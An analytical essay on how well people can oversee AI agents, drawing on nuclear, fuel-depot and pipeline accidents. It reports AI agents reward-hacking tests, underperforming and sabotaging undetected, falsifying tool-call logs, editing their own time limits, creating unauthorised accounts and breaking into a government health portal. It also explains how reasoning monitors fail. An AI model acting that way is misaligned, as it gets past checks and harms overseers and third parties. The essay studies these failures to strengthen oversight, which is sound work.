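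In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi extend this argument to agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent does the demanding parts of a task, its user has fewer chances to look for evidence, question assumptions and build knowledge. Experts may lose some of their skill, and beginners may never develop the expertise they need to judge the agent. Both groups then miss more errors.

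They add that training could make this worse. Suppose a developer trains the agent to win users' approval, treating it as a sign of success. Tired reviewers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so the agent learns to write more of them. An agent that could predict which parts of its work people won't inspect might also hide failures there.

This position paper has no new experiment, and its evidence is uneven. It cites research on skill loss and over-reliance, users' own reports, and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The essay study doesn't show that those people became worse at reviewing.

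In the programming study, more skilled programmers caught more silent defects. Frequent agent users did not do worse, although they might be expected to if delegating to agents quickly wore skills away. This comparison is weak evidence either way, because frequent users may differ in other respects and the study did not follow anyone over time. In separate interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one person said their coding skills were getting rusty because AI generated everything.

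One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, often as part of a long plan. The programming study gives the objection some support, since participants resolved 51 per cent of silent defects after seeing how their first three solutions had done, up from 28 per cent. Practice with the tasks may explain some of that, and their confidence did not become more accurate. Still, feedback on missed errors might help where practice alone does not. The billing engineer gets such feedback only if somebody traces a wrong invoice back to the change the engineer approved.

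Researchers have proposed several ways to supply that practice. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest that people regularly do their underlying task without AI. A company could have its engineers fix some billing faults themselves. Reviewers could also write down what they expect before seeing the agent's answer, so that the answer does not anchor their judgement.

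Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. That would be a serious problem in a control room, where distrustful operators may switch off a controller that works. A reviewer of agent-written code may need some distrust, but could also start rejecting good changes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi did not test their package of remedies, and they acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance.

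### Reviewers with and without the trace

None of the new experiments gave some people only an agent's output and others the same output with its trace.

| Experiments | Participants | What they could see in every condition | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 in each of three studies | The answer and the full trace | How the display summarised the trace |
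| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 | The code, which they could run and edit | Whether the code was faulty, and whether the checks exposed it |
| Sabouri and colleagues | 16 | The finished spreadsheet, including its formulas | Whether the agent paused and explained each step |

The spreadsheet experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of seeing an agent's steps, because people using the stripped-down agent saw only the finished work and a summary. But PISTA users received several kinds of help at once. The programming experiment involved access to the code, which is the agent's output, and did not vary how much people were told about how the agent produced it.

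In these experiments, people who could see an agent's work often missed errors in it, even when they checked it and felt sure. The experiments can't show whether the same people would miss more errors without seeing that work. Many participants were young, familiar with AI or employed by one technology company, and they worked in short sessions on tasks researchers chose.

A direct test would have to be much larger than the final Microsoft study, which had 24 judgements of faulty work for each interface. If reviewers who see only outputs catch 40 per cent of errors and those who also see a trace catch 55 per cent, researchers would need about 170 independent judgements of faulty work in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They would also have to count how much correct work each group rejected, since a reviewer who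 rejects everything catches every error.

The test would also need faults that leave no sign in the output. The errors in these experiments were mostly wrong answers, defective code or unmet spreadsheet requirements. None of the experiments asked people to find something like the billing agent's upload of customer data. An engineer could not find that upload from the thirty changed lines alone but might find it with the trace, though nobody in these studies measured how likely that is.

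## Whether the record of the work is true

An engineer reading the billing agent's trace can find the upload only if the trace recorded it. Process-level access is nearly always access to a record, such as a log, screenshots or the agent's own account of its work. The record may be wrong or incomplete, and the agent under review may have written it. Watching a system live doesn't remove the problem, because operators in a control room see the instruments, not the machinery.

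### The light at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It was the most serious accident in the history of US commercial nuclear power, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, although its small radioactive releases had no detectable health effects.

Just after four in the morning, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor's cooling water heated up and expanded, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as it should have. The reactor then shut itself down. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had dropped far enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open.

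The control panel's light for this valve showed whether the electric power that opened it was on, not whether the valve was open. That power had gone off, so the operators assumed the valve had shut, but it stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, the reactor lost more than 32,000 gallons of cooling water, over a third of what the system could hold.

A second instrument made the mistake worse. The plant had no gauge for the water covering the reactor core. The NRC explains that staff assumed the core was covered as long as there was enough water in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the pressure of the cooling water. This was usually reasonable, but water was now boiling inside the reactor and the steam pushed liquid into the pressuriser, so the level in the tank rose while the reactor was losing water.

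The operators acted on that reading. They had been trained never to let the system fill completely, because that makes the pressure hard to control. Emergency pumps had started automatically about two minutes into the accident. About two and a half minutes later, an operator turned one off and cut the other to a trickle. The crew then began to drain water from the reactor. When the main coolant pumps started shaking because they were pumping steam, the crew turned those off too.

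Other instruments gave good evidence of the leak. Under one of the plant's procedures, 200°F in the pipe leading from the relief valve meant the valve was open, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F. But the pipe usually ran hot because a valve leaked slightly, so the shift supervisor attributed the reading to heat left over from the valve's brief opening. More than a hundred alarms had also gone off within minutes, making it harder to pick out the few that mattered.

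At 6:22, the operators shut a second valve on the same line. Accounts differ on who thought of it. The reactor manufacturer's site representative had asked about that valve in a telephone call shortly after six, and one operator credited a supervisor arriving for the next shift. Neither man would have spent the previous two hours believing the light. The same operator testified that the crew shut the valve because they could think of nothing else to try. By 6:48, as much as two-thirds of the core was out of the water.

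### What the regulator required afterwards

The President's Commission, which investigated the accident, found that neither the relief valve nor the second valve behind it counted as "safety-related," in each case because the other valve was there. The NRC did not have to review equipment outside this category before licensing a plant, and designers did not have to make it testable.

The NRC then required every operating reactor, and every applicant for an operating licence, to display relief and safety valve positions in the control room. An NRC document from the period noted that plants generally relied on indirect indications, which could mislead. The Institution of Chemical Engineers makes the same criticism in its summary of the accident, saying that a "command to close" signal is not an adequate proxy for the valve's position.

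Engineers also looked for ways to check the valve directly. A 1980 report from EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, describes microphone-like sensors attached to the outside of a valve or to nearby pipework. Steam rushing through an open valve is far louder than the background noise when the valve is tightly shut. These sensors respond to the steam, regardless of the signal the control room has sent.

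The problem with the pressuriser needed a different remedy, so the NRC required plants to have an unambiguous, easily interpreted indication that the core was not getting enough cooling. It had to work whatever the cause, not be set off by unrelated events, give advance warning, and cover the full range from normal operation to a completely uncovered core. The pressuriser level would not have met these requirements, because boiling in the reactor could raise it.

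A company could judge an agent's log by similar criteria. An entry for "customer charged" should appear whenever a customer pays, however the agent caused the payment, and should not appear merely because the agent tried to charge someone.

### The stuck gauge at Buncefield

The light at Three Mile Island worked as its designers intended but showed the wrong thing. The instrument at Buncefield, a fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England, was measuring what it should have, but it got stuck.

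On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol began flowing into Tank 912, which could hold six million litres. A gauge measured the level and displayed it in the control room. According to the Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, a report by the British agencies that regulated the site, the displayed level stopped rising at 03:05 the next morning, although the tank continued to fill. All three high-level alarms depended on the stuck gauge, so none could sound. Supervisors usually relied on these alarms to manage filling, and they got no warning.

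A separate switch should have closed the pipeline valves if the petrol rose too high. It needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was only to prevent tampering, and did not fit one. Petrol began to overflow at about 05:37. The vapour exploded just after six, injuring more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days.

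The gauge, which had stuck 14 times since the end of August, gave the depot an inaccurate record of the tank. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again. They reported only some of these faults, and the site's defects log did not record the pattern, so the operations manager didn't know how often the gauge stuck.

Supervisors also had little to check the gauge against. Staff elsewhere controlled the pipeline, and the supervisors could not see its flow rate. Shortly before the explosion, the flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. Their single screen could show only one tank in full at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows.

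Even so, the level in a tank that is filling cannot normally stay still for two and a half hours. Later versions of the gauge system could sound an alarm when the level did not match the filling data. The system at Buncefield already had a similar function, according to a 2013 article available from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Operators could enter the movement they expected, and the system could warn them if the level did not match it. They had apparently not set this up correctly for Tank 912 that night.

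A company could run the same kind of comparison on its billing agent. If the agent's log lists 40 charges and the payment processor's ledger lists 42, a program can raise an alarm without anyone reading the log. The comparison helps only if the two lists come from different sources. At Buncefield, three alarms connected to one gauge gave no more protection against a stuck gauge than one alarm would have.

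### Three items in the log and two in the cart

Only one pizza order went wrong in the Microsoft study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. The participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added, and the participant read it and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

The participant could check the log against a live view of the browser, which the interface showed beside it. But it was easier to believe the log, and the participant had no particular reason to doubt it.

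The study doesn't explain why the log was wrong. The agent may have clicked a button to add the third item and recorded a success without checking the cart. Like the light at Three Mile Island, the entry would then have shown only that a command was given. The study also doesn't show how often such errors occur, because the researchers counted wrong results, not wrong log entries.

Summaries can repeat these errors. The researchers' checklist, for example, showed requirements as met when the agent had wrongly claimed to meet them. A program that summarises traces would make the same mistake if the traces were its only source.

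### Who writes the record

An agent's trace usually mixes records from different writers, and a person scrolling through it may not notice where one ends and another begins.

| Record | Who writes it | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Independent log | Software outside the agent's control, such as a payment processor's ledger or a network monitor | It captures a request and not the effect, misses actions that take another route, or breaks; the agent gains access to it |
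| Agent's summary | The model, during or after the work | The model misreads a result, guesses, or leaves something out |
| Chain of thought | The model, before it answers or acts | The text omits what led to the answer, or gives a reason that did not |

An independent log is usually the most reliable record, because it doesn't depend on the model's understanding of the work and the software that writes it isn't built to make the work look good. It can still be wrong or record too little. Suppose the billing agent asks the payment processor to cancel an invoice, and the processor replies that it has accepted the request. The harness will log a success, but the cancellation may fail an hour later, so the engineer needs to check the invoice itself.

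The harness may record that the agent ran a script and what the script printed, but not what the script did. If the script uploaded the customer table and printed only "done", the upload would appear in a network log but not in the trace. Screenshots can also miss content. In the Microsoft study, the software took some before the page had loaded, and the researchers had to replace them by hand.

A log is independent only while the agent can't change it. Before the attack on Hugging Face, agents had falsified some of their own tool-call records as small tests. Sending log entries to a system where the agent has no permission to edit or delete them protects existing entries, but it can't supply entries that were never made. People also leave gaps in records, as Boeing's staff did when they removed a door panel from an aircraft without recording it.

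The agent's summary is the easiest record to read and the weakest evidence. The billing agent's message that mid-month upgrades no longer cause a second charge may be true, but it leaves out the upload. A reviewer can check the summary's claims against the ledger, the code and the network log. That would not reveal the upload, though. To find it, the reviewer has to start from the independent logs and look for actions that the summary omits.

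A chain of thought can show why an agent acted as it did, which other records usually can't. A network log might show that the customer table went to an outside service. The reasoning might show that the agent uploaded it to search for duplicate charges faster, or that it had identified the upload as against the rules. Whether a supervisor can rely on the chain of thought depends on how often such reasoning appears in the text and whether it reflects the agent's real reasons.

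### How much the reasoning helps a monitor

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) measured the benefit in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They studied a model that was learning to write code and was rewarded when its code passed tests. The model found two cheats that worked on many tasks. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip tests.

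OpenAI's GPT-4o model then monitored the agent for cheating. It caught 60 per cent of cases when it saw only the agent's actions and outputs, and 95 per cent when it also read the agent's reasoning.

The reasoning helped so much because the agent often wrote plainly that it intended to get around the tests, while a cheat in a long piece of code can be hard to tell from a mistake. These figures come from two cheats by one model in training, so they are weak evidence of how well a monitor would do with other models or other kinds of misconduct.

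### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Reasoning is faithful if it describes what led to the model's answer. Researchers can't directly observe a model's real reasons, so they introduce one themselves and check whether it appears in the reasoning.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic asked models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers could infer that the hint had influenced it, after allowing for chance switches.

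Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25 per cent of these cases, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's model R1 in 39 per cent. The figures were lower, at 20 and 29 per cent, when the hint offered information that the model should not have used, such as an answer that someone had obtained without authorisation. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so the length of an explanation is not a sign that it is candid.

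The researchers also trained models in six settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99 per cent of the time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

These results are consistent with the success of OpenAI's monitor. A model can follow a hint without writing anything about it, but getting around a set of software tests usually takes planning, much of which the model does in its reasoning text. The reasoning text is therefore likely to reveal more about a complicated plan than about a simple shortcut. The billing agent could have uploaded the table with one ordinary command, which would need very little planning.

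This also means that incriminating reasoning is stronger evidence than innocent reasoning. If one run in ten involves cheating, and the monitor never raises a false alarm but catches 95 per cent of cheating, a run it doesn't flag has about a 0.6 per cent chance of involving cheating. That chance rises to about 4 per cent if the monitor catches 60 per cent of cheating, and to nearly 8 per cent if it catches only 25 per cent, which is little better than the 10 per cent chance before monitoring.

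### Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor

A model's reasoning can also become less informative over time, whether or not its developers intend this. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor is less able to detect misbehaviour from its reasoning. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The overview gives no figure for the decrease. According to The Stack, a technology news site, Astra's model card describes the decrease as "substantial" and reports significantly lower monitorability across most output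 lengths.

In some tests where OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks that the company's internal monitors missed. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid messages inside ordinary-looking text. OpenAI therefore thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which fits the experiments with hints.

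OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than its predecessor when nobody instructs it to evade monitoring. In the company's alignment evaluations, Astra was less likely to violate safety and security restrictions. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, it received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. But fewer flags could reflect better behaviour, weaker detection or both. If the system that raised the flags relied on the model's reasoning, the drop in monitorability makes the lower count harder to interpret.

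OpenAI, which now monitors Astra's tool use for outside customers, concluded that auditors need techniques beyond examining the chain of thought. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies taking one of OpenAI's design choices further, until people could not read a model's reasoning steps at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

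If reasoning did become unreadable, the billing company would still have the payment processor's ledger and the network log. The engineer could learn from these records that the customer table had left the company, but not whether the agent had misunderstood a rule or ignored it. The company would need to know which had happened to decide whether clearer instructions would prevent another upload.

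## The authority and the time to stop a system

Suppose the billing company's network log is accurate, and an engineer happens to be reading it as the agent starts to upload the customer table. The engineer can stop the upload only if they are able and authorized to cut the connection, and do so before the upload finishes.

### The time condition

A person can prevent harm only if the time they need is shorter than the time they have. They need time to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and do it. The time they have runs from the start of the harmful action until nobody can undo the harm:

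*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) < *t*(harm becomes irreversible)

Suppose first that the company holds the billing agent's edits for approval. At two in the afternoon, the agent finishes the version that wrongly discards second invoices. The engineer opens it at four, spends 25 minutes testing it on an invented customer who buys an add-on, and takes a minute to refuse it. The refusal comes nearly two and a half hours after the agent finished, but the code can't harm anyone while it waits, so the engineer could have taken a week.

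Now suppose the company applies the agent's edits at once. Twenty minutes after the code goes live, a customer upgrades, buys an add-on and isn't billed for it. No alarm sounds, because the tests passed. The finance team notices a shortfall twelve days later, an engineer takes a day to trace it to the agent's change, and the team removes the change within an hour. That may be soon enough if the company can still send late invoices, but not if it closed its accounts on day ten. Because noticing the problem took twelve of the thirteen days, a daily comparison of add-ons sold with add-ons billed would help far more than a faster way to remove code.

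The upload fails the condition in both set-ups, because holding the agent's edits doesn't delay its other actions. A table of a hundred thousand customers might take ten seconds to send. Even if a monitor raises the alarm immediately, an engineer who needs two minutes to read it and cut the connection will be too late. Only a control in place before the upload starts, such as a blocked network route, can prevent it.

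Understanding what an agent is doing can also take a long time. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. Most people would need about half an hour to read that, and an agent keeps running while they read.

### Who may stop an aircraft, a reactor or a drilling rig

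Authority to halt is the recognised right and practical means to stop a system without needing permission or facing a penalty. US rules grant it in several dangerous industries, though who holds it varies.

| | Who may act | Whether they need permission | What protects them afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | The pilot in command | No | An emergency makes it lawful to depart from the flight rules |
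| Nuclear reactor | The licensed operator at the controls | Not to shut the reactor down | Employers may not punish staff for raising safety concerns |
| Offshore oil and gas | Everyone on the facility, including contractors | Not if the danger is imminent | Company procedures must grant the authority without fear of reprisal |

Under federal aviation rules, the pilot in command has final authority over the aircraft. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break any of the general flight rules as far as the emergency requires, including by leaving the route a controller has assigned and telling the controller afterwards. If the FAA asks, the pilot must explain the decision in writing. Federal law also forbids airlines from punishing employees who report safety violations.

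Pilots also work out in advance when it will be too late to stop. Before each take-off, the crew calculates a speed called V1, below which they can abandon the take-off and halt on the remaining runway. Above V1, they normally continue even if an engine fails, because trying to stop would be more dangerous. The crew does the slow work of understanding and deciding before the aircraft moves.

At a nuclear plant, only people with an NRC licence may work the reactor controls, and one of them must be there whenever the reactor is running. An industry standard endorsed by the NRC lets this operator shut down the reactor if they judge its safety to be in jeopardy, and requires them to if readings pass the limits for automatic shutdown and the automatic system hasn't acted. In an emergency, departing further from the plant's licence requires the approval of a licensed senior operator. The NRC can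 penalise a plant that retaliates against staff for raising safety concerns, but an operator who shuts down a healthy reactor by mistake probably depends more on the attitude of the plant's managers than on that protection.

The offshore rule dates from 2013, three years after the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed 11 people in the Gulf of Mexico. Anyone on a facility may stop work or refuse a task that poses an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Anyone told to stop must comply immediately, and the person in charge must ensure that the work stops in an orderly and safe way. Work resumes only when the person with ultimate authority on the facility decides that the danger has passed, and that decision must be recorded in writing. A large floating rig can cost several hundred thousand dollars a day, so a junior contractor may still hesitate to stop work.

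One person can stop work on a rig, but restarting it requires somebody senior. Nuclear plant operators also review an unplanned reactor shutdown before restarting. A company could similarly let anyone on the team suspend its billing agent but require a named engineer to restart it.

### Seventeen hours at Marshall

On 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline belonging to the Canadian company Enbridge broke open in a wetland near Marshall, Michigan. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), reconstructs what staff in the company's Edmonton control room did next.

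The pipe ruptured at 5:58 p.m., while an operator was shutting the line down for a planned ten-hour stop. Three alarms appeared almost at once. Minutes later, the leak-detection software raised its alarm for the largest leaks. An analyst blamed column separation, a pocket of vapour in the pipe that makes the software unreliable. These pockets usually form where a pipeline climbs, but the land around Marshall is fairly flat. The alarm cleared once the oil stopped flowing, as these alarms always did, and the operators stopped worrying about the low pressure at Marshall.

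A new shift took over that evening. Enbridge did not require a written handover, and the incoming operator and shift lead later told investigators that nobody had mentioned the alarms. At 4:04 a.m., the operator restarted the line. The leak alarm returned eight minutes later, and pressure beyond Marshall stayed close to zero. A shift lead and an analyst told the operator to keep pumping. The operator told a colleague at the receiving terminal that either the line had drained "or else I'm leaking". Oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal had received only 71,062 gallons since the restart. The operator shut the line down at 5:03.

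The shift lead then called the on-call supervisor, who decided they should try again. The terminal operator, who controlled the receiving tanks but not the pumps, told investigators that he had warned both shift leads and the analyst of a possible leak. The second restart lasted from 7:20 to 7:52. Just before his shift ended, the pipeline operator said something about it "feels wrong".

On the next shift, another operator looked through the data and found the large pressure drop during the original shutdown. A shift lead asked the regional manager in Chicago whether to send someone to walk the pipeline. The manager saw no need and said they could restart it. At 11:17 a.m., a worker from a gas utility called the emergency line to say that oil was running into a creek, and the control room began closing valves within a minute. Residents had been calling 911 about the smell since 9:25 the previous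 evening.

The two restarts accounted for about 683,000 of the 843,000 gallons spilled, or 81 per cent. The clean-up had cost more than $767 million by the time of the report.

Enbridge had a rule that should have prevented most of this. In 1991, another Enbridge pipeline ruptured in Minnesota and spilled 1.7 million gallons. Staff in the same control room blamed column separation and faulty instruments, and pumped oil into the broken pipe for more than an hour. The company then told its regulator that operators would shut down a line if they couldn't explain abnormal pressure or flow within ten minutes. By 2010, staff knew this as the "10-minute rule", and it appeared in several procedures, including the one for suspected column separation. So even if the staff's explanation had been right, they should have stopped the first restart after ten minutes. Ten minutes of pumping at the average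 rate of the two restarts would have put about 75,000 gallons into the pipe.

Staff had several ways around the rule. One was a draft procedure, sent out for comment in May 2010, that started the ten minutes only after the estimated time needed to refill the line. A shift lead who knew it was a draft used it to justify pumping for longer. Staff could also easily blame column separation. One analyst told investigators that it accounted for three out of five calls in a typical shift, and that kind of record tends to make people complacent.

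Nobody was clearly responsible for the decision either. The control room expected the analyst to declare an alarm valid or false, and if the analyst declared it false, the line could restart without further approval. The analysts' own flowchart left the decision to the operator. The operator was formally required to stop the line, but took instructions from a shift lead who relied on the analyst.

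The NTSB concluded that staff had come to accept not following the procedures. Barry Strauch, an NTSB investigator, called this "a culture of deviance" (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2012). Canada's National Energy Board, which regulated the control room, also noted that staff had misread alarms and departed from approved procedures for 17 hours.

### What halting an agent involves

OpenAI also announced a timed rule in August 2026. When an automated monitor flags suspicious behaviour in a run, staff have 30 minutes to check the alert. If they don't, the run pauses, whereas at Marshall an unresolved alarm led to more pumping. But the agent can keep working for those 30 minutes, which is far too long to prevent an upload. Enbridge's experience also suggests that busy staff may dismiss an alert with a familiar explanation so that the run can continue.

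Pausing is the simplest way to stop an agent, because the harness can hold the model's next command instead of running it. This is more reliable than typing "stop" to the agent, because it doesn't depend on the model complying. Passi and Singh recount that Sakana AI, a company that built a system to automate research, set a time limit on the system's experiments. When some ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit. A stop has to be placed where the system can't change it, and this limit was not.

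A pause between steps doesn't stop a step that has already begun. If the billing agent has started a script that charges 5,000 customers, the harness can block every later command while the script keeps running. Someone also has to end the script and cancel any jobs the agent scheduled.

Cancelling an agent's credentials, the passwords and access keys it uses, stops it from reaching a service even if part of it is still running. The payment company can refuse a cancelled key. However, some cancelled keys keep working until they expire, which can take an hour or more. An agent may also have created new credentials. Investigators of the Hugging Face incident found that agents had created an unauthorised account, so cancelling only the credentials that OpenAI had issued might not have shut them out.

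Agents can also start other agents. The billing agent might hand the database search to one sub-agent and the tests to another, and stopping the billing agent doesn't necessarily stop the sub-agents. Software that restarts failed tasks may also launch a replacement for it. The company therefore needs a list of everything running on the agent's behalf. Stopping everything together is easier if it all reaches the outside world through one gateway that the company can close.

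Stopping a system doesn't undo its work. An engineer can restore the old code in seconds, because the company keeps every version, but restoring the database from last night's backup would also erase what customers did today. A refund makes up for a charge with a new transaction but won't recover an overdraft fee the charge caused, and nobody can recall a sent email.

Stopping an agent can cause damage. Suppose the billing agent is correcting accounts one at a time, cancelling the renewal invoice for the old plan and then issuing one for the new plan. If the engineer stops it between the two steps, the customer whose account it was correcting has no invoice. If the agent works in the opposite order, the customer is left with two, which is the original fault. Restarting the agent may make things worse if it has no record of where it stopped and charges people again.

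Databases can avoid leaving changes half-finished by grouping them so that either all of them take effect or none do, but a company usually can't include an outside payment service in such a group. It can instead give the engineer one control that finishes the current customer and then stops, which would suit a mistake in the invoices, and another that cuts everything off immediately, which would suit an upload in progress. The European AI Act covers part of this problem by requiring that a high-risk system can stop in a safe state, but somebody still has to work out what a safe state is for each task. A nuclear reactor, for example, goes on producing heat after it shuts down, and the core at Three Mile Island melted more than two hours after shutdown.

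Passi and Singh recommend that organisations specify who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials, inspect its traces or demand a rerun. At the billing company, these powers could easily be split between an engineer, a security team and a database administrator. If the only person who can cancel the payment key is asleep, someone has to wake them before the key can be cancelled, which adds to the time needed to act.

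### The agent on the Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an internal model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to use published statistics to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model found a way into non-public parts of a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

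Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the timeline from documents the government released in November. The dates are in Australian time, so the first was still 18 June in California.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent fails to get non-public data from another health agency, then breaks into the Medicare portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after a review of past runs |
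| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's security staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September, 6 p.m. | The agency takes the portal offline, having confirmed the weakness that day |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

OpenAI took about 54 days to discover the access and another 29 to report it. The agency took five more to close the portal, 88 days in total. The original access had happened within about an hour, so nobody could prevent it by then. But the time condition also applies to the weakness the agent had found, which anyone else could have used until the portal closed.

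OpenAI found the access by reviewing a huge number of earlier runs after the Hugging Face incident. The review also turned up activity on other Australian government sites, including one where agents had used an exposed access key. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay in telling his government and said an investigation would examine why its own systems had missed the breach. OpenAI apologised for the access in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

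The first notice was also wrong about credentials. OpenAI's email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed any, and a briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September repeated this. Ten days later, OpenAI said that the model had retrieved credentials. For more than two weeks, the people deciding how serious the breach was were working from incorrect information.

### Stopping without information, and knowing without authority

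Passi and Singh argue that a pause button helps only if the user can tell what the agent has done and when to pause it. The Medicare case largely supports them. For weeks, neither OpenAI nor Services Australia used the controls it had. OpenAI could have ended the June run at any time, but it didn't know there was a reason to. Services Australia could take its portal offline, and did so on the day it confirmed the weakness.

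Still, a person can sometimes usefully stop a system with very little information. Enbridge's 10-minute rule was for operators who didn't know what was wrong. To follow it, they needed to know only that the pressure was abnormal and that nobody had corrected it. This works where stopping is safe and causes little disruption, as is generally the case with pumps on an oil pipeline. It would be a poor rule for a billing agent halfway through a customer's invoices, or for an aircraft moving too fast to abort takeoff safely. Stopping on bad information can also be worse than doing nothing, as it was when the operators at Three Mile Island cut back the emergency pumps.

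The converse claim is that information without the authority to act on it serves only as a record. At Marshall, the terminal operator suspected a leak but could not stop the pumps. His warnings changed nothing and were mainly useful to the investigators. The pipeline operator also suspected a leak and had a written duty to stop, but a shift lead told him to carry on, so his formal authority wasn't enough.

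The gas utility worker whose call ended the Marshall spill had no authority over the pipeline. He rang an emergency line, someone answered, and the control room believed him and closed the valves. He had seen oil on the ground, which is harder to explain away than a pressure reading. OpenAI had no authority over the Medicare portal either, but it knew about the weakness in detail. It sent a report to a mailbox for tips from the public, and nobody opened the message for almost 36 hours.

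## Accidents after approvals that did not test the work

Unlike the terminal operator at Marshall, people who approve work can usually stop it by refusing to sign. But the documents they receive may give them no reason to refuse. Investigators have reconstructed four such approvals in detail, one at a nuclear plant, one at a refinery and two involving Boeing's 737 MAX airliner.

### The reactor lid at Davis-Besse

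Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, came close to a serious accident in 2002. The water that cools its reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. The reactor vessel's stainless steel lining resists the acid, but leaking water can eat into the ordinary steel outside. The vessel's lid is more than six inches thick, and 69 tubes pass through it, most of them for control rods.

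In early 2001, another plant found cracks that could have caused a similar tube to break off. That August, the NRC asked operators of similar reactors how they had inspected their lids. The plants most at risk had to inspect again by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until a refuelling stop planned for the following spring.

To justify this, the company described its inspections in 1996, 1998 and 2000. The NRC staff who read its letters had reason to think that those inspections covered nearly the whole lid and found no leaking tubes. But a crust of dried boric acid had hidden part of the lid. Workers could look in only through small openings near the lid's edge, and the plant had been postponing a plan to cut larger ones since 1990. In 2000 they tried to wash the crust off with hot water but left some behind. The engineer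 responsible recorded the job as done without deviations and reported no damage from the acid.

There were other signs of a leak. Photographs from the 2000 stop showed rust-coloured deposits that had flowed out of the openings. Filters in the plant's radiation monitors, which normally lasted about a month, had begun to clog with rust every few days. According to the NRC's inspector general, one of the agency's resident inspectors saw the report containing the photographs in 2000 but did not follow it up.

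NRC staff drafted an order that would have shut the plant by the end of 2001. The agency then agreed with FirstEnergy on a shutdown date of 16 February 2002, roughly halfway between that deadline and the planned stop. After the shutdown, ultrasonic tests found cracked tubes. In March, one of the tubes moved while workers were repairing it. When they cleared away the deposits, they found a hole about the size of a football. The acid had eaten through the full thickness of the steel, leaving only the stainless steel lining, less than a centimetre thick, to hold back water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. The NRC later estimated that the lining might have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

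The NRC's inspector general concluded in 2002 that the agency had allowed the delay largely to limit the company's costs. The agency's chairman rejected that conclusion. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2004 that the NRC had no guidance specifically for deciding whether to shut down a plant. The staff had instead used guidance on changes to operating licences, and had not always followed it. The agency also relied on a risk estimate that was too low, and even that estimate exceeded the level it generally accepted.

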